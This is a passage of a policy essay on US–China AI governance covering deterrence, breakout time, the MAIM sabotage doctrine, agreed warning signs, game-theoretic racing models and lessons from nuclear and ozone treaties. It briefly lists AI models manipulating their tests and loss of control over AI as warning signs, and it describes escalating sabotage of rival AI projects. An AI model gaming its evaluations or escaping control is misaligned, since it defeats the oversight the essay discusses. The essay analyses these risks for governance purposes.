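|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 83% | 33% |

The units are arbitrary, but the bottom row describes a government that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others. Such a government would run almost any risk of getting caught. Making the penalty a hundred times larger brings the chance of detection needed to deter it back down to one third, but a penalty that large probably means war.

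The probability p also depends on whether governments respond after inspectors find a violation. If inspectors would find a violation 90% of the time but governments would respond in time only half the time, p is 45%. That is enough to deter cheating when the gain is 10, but far too low when the gain is 1,000. If the accused state has a veto and no government will act without the Security Council, p is close to zero however good the inspectors are.

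Deterrence also depends on how much governments believe they would gain by cheating. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either superpower could get a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, cheating would gain a state less, and ordinary penalties may be enough to deter it. A government that worries about losing control of its own systems should also expect to gain less, since it would face that danger even if nobody caught it cheating. Talk of a winner-take-all race is therefore rather harmful, whether or not it is true, because leaders who believe it are harder to deter.

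### Breakout time

An agreement can stop a cheat only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

For AI, breakout time is how long a country would need to reach the forbidden capability after breaking the rules. If capability doubles every four months, then t months after the violation that country's systems are 2^(t/4) times as capable as when it started. A twelve-month enforcement process would allow an eightfold gain. The fifteen months between the 2005 finding against Iran and the Council's first sanctions would allow a gain of more than thirteenfold, while the 30-day snapback would allow only about 19%.

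Suppose breakout takes six months and inspectors need three to be sure it is happening. That leaves three months for the request, the visit, the finding and the response, and the accused state will try to delay until they run out. It would be safer to stop the suspicious computing first and argue afterwards. This is practical with chips because the owner can switch them back on. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million, so if they last five years, a month of lost use costs about $5 million, plus any losses to the owner's customers. Governments could compensate innocent owners from a common fund. They would also have to limit the number of such orders, or rivals would use accusations to slow each other down.

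### Mutual assured AI malfunction

One proposal requires no formal process. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

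The threatened responses escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects, then covertly sabotage a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. Beyond that, it might threaten targets unrelated to AI. The main red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do research on their successors with full autonomy. They want states to explain these steps to one another in advance, and to add inspections as states come to see their benefits.

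Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine it is named after. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas sabotage under MAIM aims to make the forbidden project fail. A state that expects its project to fail has little reason to start it, even if it would never learn who sabotaged it.

Critics doubt that rivals could tell in time that a country was nearing the red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Once recursive self-improvement began, it might also finish within days or weeks. The proposal also seems circular to him, because states are supposed to secure inspections by threatening sabotage but would need the inspections to know when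 to threaten it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* similarly criticizes how little rivals can observe.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also say that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and although "sufficiently" is undefined, no country has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. But a grid failure is a distinct event that everybody would notice, whereas the outside world knows how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads only because Anthropic announced it. There is also no obvious point on the way to 100% at which a rival should attack.

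Sabotage might also only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Abecassis estimates that it reached only about 11% of those it could have hit. AI developers can restore a spoiled model from a saved copy. In two tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players routinely slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but he has yet to see even missiles stop AI development in a game. Researchers at RAND add that a state gains little by giving in, since halting its program voluntarily is about as bad for it as losing the program to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful. They argue that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to everyone.

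Protecting AI projects from sabotage creates a further danger. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if better security defeated covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states agree not to harden their data centers too much. They also say that critics blame MAIM for risks that come from the race itself, because a frightened state would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM.

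They are probably right about that, and an escalation ladder that both sides understand is better than improvised attacks. But later events have made MAIM look worse as a plan for keeping the peace. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared it to the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear program. Within six months that effort had led to a second war, and the uranium is still missing. China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

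### Agreed warning signs

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that AI is approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards can keep up, and on which development steps must slow down or stop when those signs appear. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be likely enough to be detected, and its consequences serious enough, that complying makes sense. Wagman used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering, another field in which governments that distrust each other apply common rules.

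IST, the think tank that published *Ahead of Beijing*, is adapting the methods intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, to spot an approaching loss of control over AI. Possible signs include rapid growth in the research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in chip use.

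Tying responses to measurable warning signs would shorten the slowest part of enforcement, because nobody would have to prove that a government acted in bad faith. For example, if the compute needed to train a standard test model fell by more than a factor of five in a year, both countries would halve the computing power they give to AI research for ninety days. A government that refused would be openly breaking a simple rule.

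The two governments would still argue over where to set the trigger. If it is too sensitive, it will go off constantly and they will stop taking it seriously. They must also agree on who has to slow down. The leading country will usually set off the trigger first, and if it alone has to slow down, its rival catches up, so the United States would probably refuse. If both slow down, China is held back because of progress that American companies made, but it avoids falling further behind, which may be the best offer it gets.

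Companies would produce most of the measurements, and those closest to triggering a halt would have the strongest reasons to distort them. Each government would also control the mechanism for stopping its own companies. Russia and China could ignore the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran because it needed their cooperation to have any effect. A government could similarly leave its data centers running, unless their chips needed a license that both countries had to renew.

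## Getting states to join, stay and update the rules

Threats work poorly against a country as strong as the one making them, so an agreement between the United States and China will last only if both would rather stay in it than leave. Smaller countries need a reason to join too. Because AI changes quickly, members must be able to update the rules without negotiating a new treaty each time.

### Two small games

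A government can race to develop AI even if it would prefer that nobody did. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how much a country values each outcome.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if a lone winner gains a lot | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if a lone winner gains less | 3 | 2 |

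If racing alone is worth 5, racing is always the better choice. A country that races gets 5 instead of 4 when the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 when the other races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back.

Now suppose racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it built. Holding back becomes the best response to a country that holds back, but racing is still the best response to one that races. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back pays 4p on average and racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when

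4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

This is a trust game. Even though both governments want the same outcome, one that is 60% confident its rival will hold back should race, while one that is 70% confident should not. Inspections can raise confidence by that much. They help much less in a prisoner's dilemma unless getting caught has consequences, because being sure that the rival will hold back only makes racing safer. Fear of a mutual race also encourages restraint in the trust game. If mutual racing were worth 1 instead of 2, a government would need to be only 50% confident to hold back.

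Countries are more likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. A country that breaks the truce gains 1 in that round, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival races from then on. A government therefore has no reason to break the truce if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This deterrent disappears if winning one round settles the contest for good, as believers in a decisive AI advantage expect.

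In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build a more realistic version in which two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the best model gets further ahead of safety. The firms race when this risk is low but not when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their unreleased models for a while. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

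### Which game the two governments think they are in

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that each country cares about its capability relative to its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. It also assumes that governments see defeat by a rival as a more immediate threat than losing control of AI. *Against racing to AGI* argues that winning may bring less advantage than this implies, because a lead of one generation of models may not bring military dominance and the country behind could steal the leader's model.

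Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that either game is possible, depending mostly on how bad each government thinks losing control would be. In their model, racing is most tempting when the two countries are closely matched, as the United States and China are now. They argue that alarm is rising, citing a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and conducted the poll. But governments decide whether to race, so voters' fears matter only if leaders share them or need those votes.

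Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" describes a prisoner's dilemma. His talks with Xi about guardrails are only weak evidence that the two countries might cooperate, because talking is easy. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It also reports that Bessent, speaking about the same meeting, said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

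Being first to superintelligence may be worth less to China, which would make its position closer to the trust game. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that Xi speaks of winning "advantages" in AI and that Chinese policy treats the technology mainly as a means to other ends, such as economic growth. On the other hand, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Spending is better evidence than speeches, but this is a company's spending and not the government's. The United States seems to be acting as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, and China's view is unclear. That is enough to keep both countries racing, because in either game the best response to a rival determined to race is to race too.

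The design of an agreement can change states' incentives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests choosing the kind of agreement under which defecting first would least improve a country's chance of winning. Negotiators can also make membership more valuable, as the nuclear and ozone treaties tried to do in different ways.

### The nuclear bargain

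Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promised never to get them. In return, Article IV recognized their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI committed members, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The IAEA still helps poorer countries use nuclear technology to treat cancer and control insect pests.

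Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never did, and North Korea left. Most countries had no plans for a bomb, and some that might have wanted one, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection, so the treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology was probably not the main reason so many joined.

Many members feel cheated. The nuclear powers still have about 12,000 warheads between them. Supplier countries restrict exports of enrichment technology, which members without the technology see as a breach of Article IV. In 2008 the suppliers also exempted India from their rules, so India could buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its bombs. But the suppliers have a good reason to restrict exports, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that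 Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country has joined.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to meet its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to pay for those countries' switch to other chemicals. Richer members have since given the fund more than $4 billion. Rich and poor countries have seven seats each on the committee that runs it, and neither group can outvote the other. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for this kind of help.

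The protocol also gave countries an economic reason to join. Members could not import the listed chemicals from non-members from 1990, or export those chemicals to them from 1993. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out would therefore have lost suppliers and customers.

The rules for chemicals already on the list were also easy to tighten. Members can speed up the cuts by an "adjustment", which binds everyone about six months after official notice with no new ratification, whereas adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 they decided that richer countries should stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996.

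The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and the US government calculated that cutting CFCs would pay for itself many times over even if no other country did the same. The United States was therefore in neither of the two games, because cutting CFCs was its best choice whatever others did. A government that slows AI down gives up something it wants and can't buy a substitute.

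### What an AI agreement could offer

Access to advanced models is the obvious equivalent of peaceful nuclear technology. A developer can let another country's hospitals and laboratories use a model without handing over its parameters, and can withdraw access if the country breaks the rules. But governments will hesitate to depend on a service that a foreign company or president can switch off during an unrelated dispute. The IAEA dealt with a similar worry by storing reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. An AI agreement could guarantee members some computing time in several countries. Access would be a weaker incentive wherever free open-weight models were good enough.

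Computing power is a stronger but more dangerous inducement. Fudan University describes a reported American decision to let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, though Nvidia has since stopped the sales. In 90 days, the full allotment of roughly 750,000 chips could have done more than four times the computation used to train Grok 4. Shipping chips as a reward could repeat the mistake made with India's reactor. Renting members computing power in monitored data centers, where the owner can end the lease, would be safer.

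Medical benefits would give countries with no AI industry a good reason to join. A fund could pay for these countries to test and make drugs that researchers find with AI, or for laboratories that detect outbreaks. Withholding the benefits would be a poor penalty, because few governments would want to punish a country by denying its patients medicine. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, a fund like the Montreal Protocol's could also pay small DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which would cost far less than replacing refrigerator factories.

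Giving other states a say in the rules costs no money, but powerful states find it hard to do. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a council that initially includes only the United States and China decides on amendments, and other members can only make recommendations. They expect most countries to join anyway, because of the two powers' influence, the security the treaty offers and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they would reserve sanctions for reluctant countries. This approach might get countries to join, but they would have the same grievance as many NPT members.

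It is still unclear what China and the United States would offer each other. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a forum post, suggests replacing American export controls with controls on computing power that apply equally to both countries. AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further and proposes a US-China deal that would rule out a rapid, AI-driven explosion in capabilities and open up AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Washington would refuse the parts of Plan A that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

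This is a serious objection that no fund can resolve. It is weaker if the American lead is only a few months, because the United States would then be giving up an advantage it may soon lose anyway.

### How long agreements take

| Agreement | Negotiations began | Signing opened | Took effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965, with the first American draft | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |
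| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980, with a working group in Geneva | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Biological weapons protocol | January 1995 | Never | Never | Abandoned after 6½ years |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 2 years |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Ireland had proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons in 1958, for example, and governments began talking about an ozone treaty in 1982.

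If AI capability doubles every four months, it would double about six times during a negotiation as fast as the Montreal Protocol's and almost fourteen times during one like the NPT's. A limit designed for the models in use when talks began would be out of date by the time they ended.

States could agree on a framework first and add limits later. The Montreal Protocol was quick partly because governments had already signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on chemicals. Two months after the signing, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But a framework can also give states an excuse to delay. The UN climate convention took effect in 1994, and its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues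 review, suggest reducing that risk by listing the planned protocols in the framework, with timelines for negotiating them.

Governments can also take matching steps without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service. But neither had to let inspectors check, and the United States later accused Russia of breaking some of its promises.

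The United States and China could start with matching laws on AI testing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China already requires developers to register and test models, and that its rules have not dramatically slowed innovation. The United States could adopt its own requirement and invite China to match any stricter tests.

The leader may also have some time to act first. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from and needs about twelve months to catch up. That figure is an assumption taken from AI Futures Project, not a measurement. The leading government could use part of that time to take a first step, and cancel it if its rival did not respond.

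The remaining option is to write a treaty now and keep it ready for a crisis. *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, another forum post, describes how an American government that suddenly recognized an existential risk might accept a treaty with China that had seemed unthinkable. Preparation helped after Chernobyl. Governments quickly finished the early notification convention, partly because the IAEA had published accident-reporting guidelines the year before.

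But a draft treaty on AI can go out of date before states take it up, as part of Scher and colleagues' draft already has. A loss of control might also leave nobody able to negotiate. Scher and colleagues therefore propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. That seems better than choosing only one of these approaches, since matching national steps would give governments practical experience to use in the draft.

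### Joining, changing and leaving

A treaty usually binds no one until enough governments ratify it, however many have signed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States, China, India and North Korea. Several have not ratified, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An agreement on self-improving systems should require ratification by the United States, China and perhaps the main chip-making countries. One on biological weapons could begin with any twenty or thirty countries and add the rest later.

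Once in force, an AI agreement would need something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can change definitions and methods unless the council vetoes the change. Montreal's original voting rule would work poorly for AI. If members failed to reach consensus, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of them, together accounting for at least half of all members' consumption of the controlled substances. If the rule measured computing power instead, no adjustment could pass without the United States, whose companies own most of the world's supply. Requiring separate majorities of countries with and without frontier developers would be fairer, though the United States and China would probably still insist on a veto.

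Even an agreement that everyone obeys can become unstable if nobody updates it. In Gan's example, computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can advance. At the start, the lagging country would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier. After two years it would need less than six, which leaves its rival less time to respond, so both countries have to pay for more monitoring. At month 18.9, deterring cheating starts to cost more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents cooperation from the start.

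The exact figures come from assumed payoffs and should not reassure anyone. The direction of the result is more believable, and it is unfavorable for Plan A, which Gan describes as pausing frontier development from 2035 to 2040. An agreement on that scale would probably also have to limit the growth of computing power or make monitoring much cheaper.

Strict exit clauses help keep countries in a treaty but can discourage them from joining. The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea used that clause. Scher and colleagues' draft is much stricter, because a country would have to give up its large clusters before leaving and others could still attack its AI projects afterwards. This makes it difficult to cheat by withdrawing, but it barely counts as a right to leave, and it is hard to imagine two-thirds of the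 US Senate voting for it. A milder clause could keep inspectors in place throughout the notice period and require the country to return any chips it had received as a member.

### Ending a halt

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their open-ended halt when researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse exist. They would also want a globally monitored project to carry on development. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are reasonable, but so broad that an opponent of AI could always say they had not yet been met.

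Critics of a halt worry that a temporary limit will become permanent, as has happened before. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists later developed a method for setting safe catches, which the commission accepted in principle but never used to allow commercial whaling. The ban is still in force because lifting it takes a three-quarters vote and many members now oppose whaling altogether. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also extended its initial 25-year term indefinitely in 1995.

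In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after it had written rules for reviewing such work. The government had a specific task to complete during the pause and could end it alone. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, ending the halt would require both the United States and China to agree, and whichever country was behind might prefer to wait.

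Supporters of a long halt can answer that an end date is risky too, because a treaty can expire while the danger remains. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 although both countries still had thousands of warheads. Scher and colleagues also argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and that leaders could settle for a shorter one later.

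The rule for ending the halt depends on what should happen if the two governments disagree. Requiring both to vote to end it would let either make it permanent, while requiring both to vote to renew it would let either restart the race. A compromise would be to loosen the limits on training in small steps on fixed dates, unless independent assessors find that the agreed safety tests have failed. Neither government could then keep the halt going alone, and a disagreement would lead to a small increase in training instead of a sudden race.
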